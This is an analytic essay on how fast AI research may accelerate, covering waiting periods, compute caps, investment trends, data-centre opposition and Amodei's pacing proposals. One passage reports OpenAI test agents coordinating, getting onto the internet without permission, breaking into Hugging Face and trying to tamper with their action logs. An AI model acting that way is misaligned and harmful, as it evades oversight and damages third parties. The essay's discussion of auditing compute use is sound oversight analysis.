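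A shorter delay doesn't always make the transition from AGI to superintelligence faster. In one scenario, a few closed companies have a delay of 0.3 years but share little with each other, and the transition takes about six years. In another, the delay is 0.5 years but improvements spread easily between companies, and the transition takes under three years. The feedback loop in the second scenario is self-amplifying only across the network as a whole, because one company's discoveries speed up research at the others.

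Burtsev chose the strength of the loop to produce a range of outcomes, and nobody has measured it directly, so these years are not forecasts. Comparing the scenarios is still useful because it suggests that a strong loop with a long delay can produce faster progress than a weak loop with a short one.

### Deliberate delays as a test

If the interval between generations controls the pace of progress, lengthening it should slow progress down. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced two delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to allow more time for safety. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

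Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delays, so the estimates of their effects come from simulation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's own results for two milestones: AI good enough to automate all AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The two sets of results agree fairly well, but they are not independent.

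| Wait before a new model may do capabilities research | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

Each day of the 14-day wait therefore delays superintelligence by more than two days. By contrast, Lifland reports that Anthropic's 42-day delay of pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

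The main reason is that the 14-day wait applies to each new generation. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that a runaway loop would go through six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, yet Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that. They explain that the company continues its research during each wait, using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

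A simple calculation shows how much of a wait the company actually loses. Let a new model make research $s$ times as fast as the previous one. During a wait of $d$ days, the older model gets through as much work as the new one would in $d/s$ days. The time lost is

$$d\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast ($s = 1.5$), a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days and a 14-day wait delays it by just under five. Over six generations, the delays total 120 and 28 days. These totals are near the simulated results of 126 and 37 days, partly because of the choice of 1.5.

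The formula holds only while a generation takes longer than the wait. If new generations arrive every month, a 60-day wait leaves researchers with a model two generations old, and they lose a larger share of the time. The waits also add up over successive generations. Both effects help explain why the same rule delays the later milestones more than the earlier one.

The delay to pretraining happens once, while people still do much of the research. Losing two or three days out of 42 is equivalent to research running 5% to 7% slower for six weeks. If Anthropic had also stopped all its research, it would have lost close to the full six weeks. But the research continues, so the company will start its January run with better methods than it had in November. For the same reason, annawang's proposal restricts the use of new models but not their training, because better algorithms would otherwise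 accumulate during the wait and the next run would use them all at once.

Anthropic can also improve its existing models through further training while the pretraining run waits. The simulated waiting period prevents this, because Lifland assumes, generously by his own account, that it covers every improvement to a model, however small, from January 2027 on. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Under annawang's version, a new model would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last model that completed a waiting period, so small steps that added up to a substantial improvement would still trigger a wait.

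Limiting an input to research can slow it more than either kind of delay. A cap slows research every day, whichever model is doing it, while a waiting period only makes researchers use a slightly older model. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that allowing only 15% of compute for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

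A stricter rule would stop companies from using any model above a set level of capability for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls this a freeze, and calls a waiting period a lag. In Burtsev's terms, a lag lengthens $\tau$ and leaves $R$ unchanged, so a loop that is already amplifying itself continues to do so more slowly. Under a freeze, models above the limit add nothing to research, so $R$ falls to zero once AI reaches that level. elifland and romeo would ideally combine a lag or freeze with a compute cap, because the cap starts to slow research immediately and the restriction on models has its main effect later.

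## Whether investment will keep feeding the loop

Even without a legal cap, compute for research becomes scarce if AI companies can no longer pay for more of it. So far the investment loop has supplied the money. Companies fund chips, data and staff with revenue from today's models and with money from investors, who base their funding on what they expect later models to do.

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. A company can therefore expand years before its models earn enough to cover the cost, but only while investors believe that the models eventually will.

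### The money so far

Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Anthropic's has grown much faster. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* puts its growth in 2025 at around 800%, or ninefold, and mentions a report that its revenue was approaching $45 billion a year by early May 2026. Gil's *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier* gives a rumoured figure of about $30 billion for OpenAI and puts all AI revenue at 0.25% to 0.5% of US GDP. These figures are second-hand and several months old, so revenue is probably higher now. Revenue has grown regularly enough that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding.

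Spending on the equipment is far larger. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The totals are worldwide and include some warehouses and offices, so they are only roughly comparable with US GDP.

| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
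|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The 2026 forecast, made in June, now looks slightly low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October the four largest spenders, excluding Oracle, expected to spend $720–740 billion this year. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

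Much of this money goes to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Xinhua (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that the company's quarterly sales were $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year before. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than spending grows, because each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar.

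### One company and the whole economy

A single AI company can grow this way even if AI barely affects the wider economy, because it can win customers from a rival and buy more chips without noticeably raising their price. The industry as a whole can't do either. If every company wants twice as many chips and the factories can't make that many, some of the extra money only pushes up prices.

In the loop through the whole economy, AI raises total output, and people invest part of the increase in more computing power. The evidence for this loop is weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. AI companies also collect only part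 of the value they create, since many people would pay far more for a chatbot than they do.

AI already shows up in GDP figures, but mostly as spending. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US output in the year to the end of 2025. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later finds a profitable use for it, so this contribution doesn't show that AI has made the economy more productive.

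### How two weak loops can make a strong one

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors, whereas most arguments about runaway progress consider software alone. Progress in one sector, or automation of its research, makes research in the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips allow more software experiments. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of new discoveries.

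A simplified case with two inputs, software and computing power, shows how the loops combine. When an input is 1% larger, the amount added to it each year must also be 1% larger to keep its growth rate the same. Suppose 1% better software speeds up software discovery by 0.6% and chip purchases by 0.5%, while 1% more computing power speeds up chip purchases by 0.6% and software discovery by 0.5%. If only software improves by 1%, discovery speeds up by only 0.6%, so the software loop fades by itself. The money loop by itself fades for the same reason. But if software and computing power both rise by 1%, discovery and purchases each speed up by 1.1% (0.6% plus 0.5%), so both inputs grow at a faster rate.

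For any number of inputs, the numbers form a table, or matrix, $M$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.5\\0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(M)=1.1$$

The dominant eigenvalue, $\rho(M)$, measures how strongly the whole network amplifies growth. Cunningham and colleagues, who use this framework, say that acceleration sustains itself when $\rho(M)>1$. If better software brought in no extra money, the two numbers on the other diagonal would no longer reinforce each other, and $\rho(M)$ would drop to 0.6.

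Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a sum of loops. Let $r$, $u$ and $c$ be the return to research, the response of research effort to capability and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, as in the software-only condition. Let $y$ be the response of a company's budget to capability, $t$ the response of capability to training compute, and $s$ the weight of compute in research. Leaving out data, the condition is

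$$\underbrace{ruc}_{\text{better research}}+\underbrace{yt}_{\text{larger training runs}}+\underbrace{rscy}_{\text{more compute for research}}>1$$

They don't estimate the sum, but the figures already given allow a rough attempt. The engineers' reported fourfold productivity gain makes the research term 0.28 if labour has half the weight in research. If revenue triples each year while models gain about 17 ECI points, each point brings in about 6.5% more money. With $r=1$, $c=t=6.5$ and $s=0.5$, the other terms are 0.42 and 0.21:

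$$0.28+0.42+0.21=0.91$$

Each term is less than half the amount required for an acceleration, but their sum is close to it. If the return to research were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be about 1.16.

The 6.5% figure is the weak point because it is based on assuming that better models caused all the growth in revenue, although some came from people who were slow to start using existing models. It also assumes that a company's budget will keep responding in the same way however large the industry becomes. If budgets had to grow in line with GDP, which has hardly responded to AI so far, $y$ would be close to zero and the sum would fall back towards 0.28. The case for a combined explosion therefore depends on AI starting to raise GDP before the industry outgrows its present sources of money.

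Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as the remaining tasks were automated fast enough. The 5% figure is modest, but full automation of software research is a strong assumption, since AI agents still do poorly at choosing what to investigate. Six years is also a short time to turn investment into hardware.

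### From a budget to a working data centre

The delay depends on how much a company wants to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long each step takes.

| What the company needs | Size of investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
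| A very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip plant | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip plant | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in spending lengthens the delay by about a year. Few investors would fund a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are so uncertain. Epoch AI expects them to fund a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so longer construction also delays their decisions. OpenAI's computing hardware was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and grew 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would take it to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that, with the longer delays, it would reach that value in 2035.

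Spending in 2026 has departed from this cautious pattern. It roughly doubled, growing faster than in either of the two previous years, and companies have made commitments far in advance. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Investors are evidently willing to fund further expansion before seeing the returns on the last one.

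The physical delays are harder to avoid. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with new capacity. Power plants take years to build, and local opposition can hold up a data centre that already has funding and chips. But some delays can be shortened. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal, and developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money. Epoch AI suggests that robots and AI-designed projects might eventually speed up construction too, though it calls this very speculative.

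For the next few years, most additional chips will have to come from plants that already exist or are under construction. An AI breakthrough in 2027 could, within weeks, raise the price companies will pay for chips, but a new plant ordered in response would not open before 2031.

### What slower growth in compute would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works out what happens to AI's time horizon if companies add compute more slowly. Compute enters the model twice, through larger training runs and through more experiments. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, $g_C$, the time horizon grows at the rate

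$$g_H=\gamma\,(1+r)\,g_C$$

where $r$ is again the return to research and $\gamma$ is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. If compute grows at half its old rate, the time horizon does too.

To test whether $\gamma$ is constant, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family were trained in nearly the same way, so they differ mainly in compute. Ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was nearly a straight line on a logarithmic chart. However, it levelled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are not much evidence.

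They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If it had to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the slowdown would delay the same milestone by seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after growth has slowed. If the levelling off at the largest sizes is real, the delays would be longer still, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

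These dates are already outdated, because they assume that the time horizon doubles every seven months, and METR's latest figure is about 3.6 months. The formula also has trouble explaining the faster doubling, because it lets the time horizon grow twice as fast only if compute does. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the change at Anthropic, so new training methods or help from AI must have contributed. The model leaves out both, because compute is its only input to algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could make much more difference, because their number can rise without new hiring.

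The formula still shows roughly how much depends on money. If spending doubles each year while computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, the remaining factor of 1.65 comes from better chips and from companies moving money from other equipment into AI. The table assumes that this factor stays the same, that spending growth changes immediately and that the time horizon starts at 27 hours.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to a work-month | Time to a work-year |
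|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3-fold | 3.6 months | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 40% | 2.3-fold | 5.1 months | 13.5 months | 32 months |
| none | 1.65-fold | 8.6 months | 23 months | 53 months |

Even if spending stopped growing, AI would reach a horizon of one work-year in about four and a half years. Progress would be much slower than the current trend but only slightly slower than it was for most of 2019 to 2025.

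### How long spending can keep doubling

Spending can't double every year for long, because it would overtake the economy that pays for it. Nvidia's latest quarter corresponds to about $463 billion a year. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and 5% of that is $6 trillion. The number of doublings needed to get there is

$$\log_2\frac{6{,}000}{463}\approx3.7$$

If world output grows by 5% a year in money terms, Nvidia's revenue would have to double four times to reach 5% of it. At one doubling a year, that would happen in late 2030, and two years later Nvidia's revenue would be close to a fifth of world output. Spending on data centres, electricity and staff would be additional.

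Cunningham and colleagues list economic growth as a possible limit on computing power, alongside electricity and capital. AI could raise this limit by making the economy grow much faster, but it would have to do so within a few years, and firms expect far slower growth than that.

Growth in spending may slow well before it reaches any such limit. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would be only 35% to 40% more than in 2026, when spending roughly doubled. Slok (2026) reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that forecasters expect spending of about 3% of GDP in each year from 2027 to 2029. At a constant share of GDP, spending would grow only as fast as the economy, which is close to the bottom row of the table. But forecasters have had to raise their figures before. Amazon, Alphabet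 and Meta all raised their spending plans for 2026 between January and October.

### Spending that depends on belief

The largest companies used to pay for their data centres comfortably out of profits, but that is becoming harder. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined. In the third quarter of 2026, only Microsoft's was positive. To spend $270 billion more in 2027, the four would need to bring in around $200 billion more from their businesses, borrow, or use up savings.

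Investors have begun to react to AI spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes how Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value, about $500 billion, the day after it reported its results in October, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Both falls had other causes besides AI spending. Alphabet's search business had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and some investors feared that AI was taking its customers. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it reported 48% growth in its cloud business, so investors still reward AI spending when they can see the revenue.

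The companies also depend on each other. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on promises by OpenAI and Anthropic to use large amounts of Amazon's computing power. But the two AI companies need investors' money to keep those promises. If investors lost confidence in them, Amazon could lose customers for data centres it had already built.

Earlier booms show how quickly this can happen. Slok notes that investment in telecommunications peaked at 1.2% of US GDP in 2000 and then collapsed, tipping the economy into a mild recession. AI spending is set to reach more than twice that share, though still less than half the housing boom's peak of 6.6% in 2005. The internet became as useful as the telecommunications investors had hoped, but too late for many of them. AI could likewise live up to expectations even if nobody will pay for new data centres for several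 years.

Wachter and Wachter read the same spending more optimistically. They assume that companies invest only what they expect to earn back, and calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom to justify the plans for 2027. That alone would add five percentage points to US GDP by 2030, and further jumps of the same size could add up to 58. By comparison, one earlier estimate based on the tasks AI can do put the productivity gain at 0.7 points over ten years. But the method shows only what companies would have to believe, and it would also have made telecommunications companies look well informed in 1999, before the telecom crash.

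### Cheaper AI and higher returns

Progress might not slow much if investment falls, partly because AI is getting cheaper. Meta says its AI system Muse is expensive to run now, but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Companies have an interest in making optimistic forecasts, and the estimate Tadepalli uses for better algorithms alone is closer to threefold a year. If compute grew only 1.65-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency still tripled, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year, compared with tenfold now. But fewer new chips would also mean fewer experiments, so efficiency might not keep tripling.

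Falling AI prices could raise or lower revenue. When the price of an AI ability falls tenfold, customers must use more than ten times as much of it before the seller earns more. At the moment they seem willing to. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. If that changed, cheaper AI would help customers and research but would bring in less money to spend on chips.

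Automated research could also make chips more valuable to their owners. A chip that can run a capable AI researcher is worth more than one that can only answer customers' questions, so companies would have reason to buy more of them even if sales to customers stood still. The prospect of such an advance can raise spending before it happens. In Wachter and Wachter's model, without costs of adjustment, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to

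$$\left[(1-p)+p\,b^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of another jump in productivity next year, $b$ is the size of the jump and $\alpha$ is capital's share of income. With a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump and a capital share of one third, companies want about 78% more capital than if they expected no jump.

The same formula shows how far spending could fall. If investors stopped expecting another jump, companies would own 78% more equipment than they wanted, even though AI would be no less useful than before. They could stop buying chips until enough of the old ones had worn out. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so most of the existing computing power would stay in use for some time. Research would continue on a nearly fixed supply of chips, and further acceleration would have to come from software alone.

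## Whether society will speed up or slow down the loop

People other than investors also react to AI progress in ways that affect its pace. As models improve, rival companies and governments try to keep up, customers buy more, and researchers move into the field. Meanwhile, towns refuse data centres, lawmakers propose limits, and some developers choose to go slower. Each reaction changes a particular input to progress, sometimes only after years.

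| Reaction | What it changes first | Effect on progress | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between companies | how companies use their present chips and staff | faster | weeks |
| Rivalry between states | access to chips, willingness to regulate | mostly faster | months to years |
| Demand from users | revenue, then purchases of chips | faster | 6 months to 3 years |
| Talent entering the field | number of researchers | faster | months |
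| Local opposition | new data centres | slower | 1 to 3 years |
| Law | depends on the law | slower | long to pass, then immediate |
| Restraint by developers | use of new models, start of training | slower | immediate |

The delays for chips and buildings follow Epoch AI's estimates of construction times, and the others are rough judgements.

### Rivals, customers and recruits

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such short leads give a company good reason to adopt anything that speeds up its research. Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, partly because doing so would give them a major competitive edge. Companies can also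 respond to rivals quickly, because they can move chips from customers to experiments, or cut short their tests of a new model, without buying anything.

Amodei accepts that Anthropic adds to this pressure. He calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts safer practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He writes that the strategy works best for the leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively. This weakens the case for staying in front.

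The strategy is supposed to work through recruitment. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they want the job. Either way, new recruits add to the research workforce within months, and their effect on the pace of AI progress depends on whether they work on capabilities or safety.

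AI companies eventually use customers' payments to buy more chips, which speeds up progress. Until those chips arrive, though, serving more customers leaves fewer chips for research. Companies can also train on a small part of what customers do with the models, which gives those with many users an advantage.

Rivalry between states makes governments reluctant to slow their own companies. Amodei opposes a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Rivalry can also lead a state to restrict progress elsewhere, as the US does with export controls that limit China's access to chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that if one state seemed about to turn an intelligence explosion into a decisive military advantage, others might threaten or attack it.

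### Opposition to data centres

Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that project cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that opponents stopped more than 20 projects in the first quarter of 2026.

Later counts also estimate the projects' value. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* includes projects that opponents only delayed, as does its second-quarter count, reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, as does the climate company Relae, whose figures appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

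| Counted by | Quarter of 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | first | blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | second | blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | third | cancelled | not given | $130 billion |
| Relae | third | cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The two estimates for the third quarter differ by a factor of two. Heatmap thinks even its higher figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost. The rise in cancellations is clearer, since Relae counted 16 in the third quarter of this year, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

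State and local governments are restricting data centres, some before anyone has proposed a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres in New York and a pause on grid connections in Texas. Independence County in Arkansas has a moratorium until 2031, though it had received no specific proposal. Seventeen ballot measures on data centres advanced during the 2026 election cycle, and both Democratic and Republican states have passed restrictions.

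Heatmap compares the $260 billion of projects cancelled in the first nine months of 2026 with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year. This comparison overstates how much opponents have cut spending, because developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years and can try again in another town. The projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, while Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites a forecast that US data centres will need 106 gigawatts by 2035. Opposition also fails to stop some projects. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later.

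Computing capacity now grows 3.3-fold a year, so companies add 230 chips for every 100 in use. If stronger opposition stopped a quarter of these additions, growth would fall to about 2.7-fold a year. If time horizons depend only on compute, as assumed earlier, they would double roughly every 4.3 months instead of every 3.6, and a horizon of one work-month would be about 11 months away instead of nine and a half. Even this delay would start late, because most of the data centres that will open in the next year are already under construction.

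### Distrust and the law

Public opinion would support more restrictions. Most US adults said in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll that AI is developing too fast, and Fortune (2026) cites a June poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes. These opinions constrain AI companies only once they change votes, planning decisions or where people choose to work. People may also oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills and have no view on how fast AI should improve.

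Few laws yet limit AI development itself. The moratoriums restrict where companies can build, but a company can still train whatever it likes on the chips it has. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the states have led regulation so far and that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington.

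In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A legislature might pass one major law in the four years that AI took to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at AI companies. Once in force, though, a law can have an effect sooner than blocking a data centre, because a limit on how companies use existing chips or models would affect research the same day.

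Laws that slow the sale of AI products affect the research loop less directly. Cunningham and colleagues expect that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow deployment even if the loop became strong enough to sustain itself. Companies would then earn less and eventually buy fewer chips, but their researchers could keep using the newest models.

### Amodei's two essays

The most prominent call for restraint is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by the head of a leading AI company (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues for what he calls pacing, in which AI companies deliberately improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without stopping.

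He gave two reasons. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. METR's later assessment supports part of this, at least for Anthropic. Chan and colleagues also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

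The second reason was an incident at OpenAI, which had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a message board to coordinate, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

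Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and act for long periods, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. He estimates that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In some cases they would need government support to do this because of legal obstacles. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

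The November essay added proposals for a US law. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block dangerous models, including those a company planned to use only internally. The law would also impose the 60-to-90-day wait on research with new models, and an agency could lengthen that wait substantially. States could generally pass stricter laws, and companies that obeyed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

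By then, Anthropic had itself delayed its next pretraining run, adopted the 14-day wait, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. The company had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

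The transfers reduce the number of people improving capabilities. The pause on releases may reduce revenue, but it does little to slow the research loop as long as Anthropic's own researchers can use the models.

### No visible slowdown yet

No measurement shows that any of this has slowed frontier progress. In November, METR still found time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, and the largest technology companies had raised their spending plans during the year. In *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, Stan (2026) had counted 833 opposition groups by June, but the industry kept building. The day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind said a leap in its Gemini models came from AI helping to improve itself.

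It is too early to conclude that the restraints don't work. Most of the cancelled data centres would not have opened before 2027, and Anthropic's delay only began in November. The delay's effect may be impossible to detect even later. If simulations are right that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, that is far less than the normal variation in the time between releases. Moving senior researchers could matter more, since choosing what to work on is still largely a human job, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell what those researchers would otherwise have discovered.

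Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, the reader Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on further training anyway. Another reader answered that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause, given how publicly Amodei had announced it. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but much less than an audit of how the company used its chips.

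Anthropic's restraint didn't lose it investors' goodwill either, at least at first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the essay, having fallen below their initial price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have expected stricter limits.

### Too little, or too much to give away

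Gould and Bostock judge the plan by Amodei's own goal of gaining an extra year or two. In their simulation, a 60-day wait gained only about four months.

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He supports most of the proposed law, but expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. His group, the AI Futures Project, would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, US companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

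Häggström wants Anthropic to stop on its own and raise the alarm, whatever its competitors do. He thinks slowing down is the wrong response, and compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the first essay he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second he revised this to 85.

The opposite objection is that a company or country that slows down lets someone less careful take the lead. A reader called RogerDearnaley, also commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's position on these grounds. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. If only Anthropic stops, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

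The argument depends on two further numbers, the chance that Anthropic would otherwise win and the chance that its example would persuade others. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the probability of a good outcome to 90%. If Anthropic were certain to win, stopping would be better only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of bringing about that slowdown. If Anthropic had only a one-in-three chance of winning, carrying on would give a 67% chance of a good outcome, and stopping would be better if it had more than about a 22% chance of bringing about the slowdown. Because the leading companies are only months apart, Anthropic's chance of winning is probably closer to one in three. Nobody knows whether a unilateral stop would have even a 22% chance of persuading others.

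The same concern applies to a national law. If China kept its present pace, a four-month delay would use up a third to two thirds of a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has room for reasonable precautions, and agrees with Amodei that it has other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants to keep export controls and supports three bills to strengthen US chip policy. These measures could lengthen the lead, but not to the many years that Lifland wants. A slowdown long enough to satisfy the critics who think pacing is too weak would therefore require China to cooperate or the United States to accept losing its lead. The two countries have begun to cooperate in a small way, with a hotline for reporting incidents.

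### A 15% cap on research compute

The AI Futures Project has proposed a more direct way to slow research. Larsen and Dean want companies to spend no more than 15% of their compute on improving capabilities. The cap would cover experiments, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and running the AI agents that help with any of this. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety.

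The first step would be to verify how AI companies use their chips. A company would log every job on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the chip and the hours. AI and human reviewers would then separate the jobs that improve capabilities from those that don't, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean argue that almost any limit on AI development needs such a system, because a company could otherwise break the limit by using chips that it hides or misreports.

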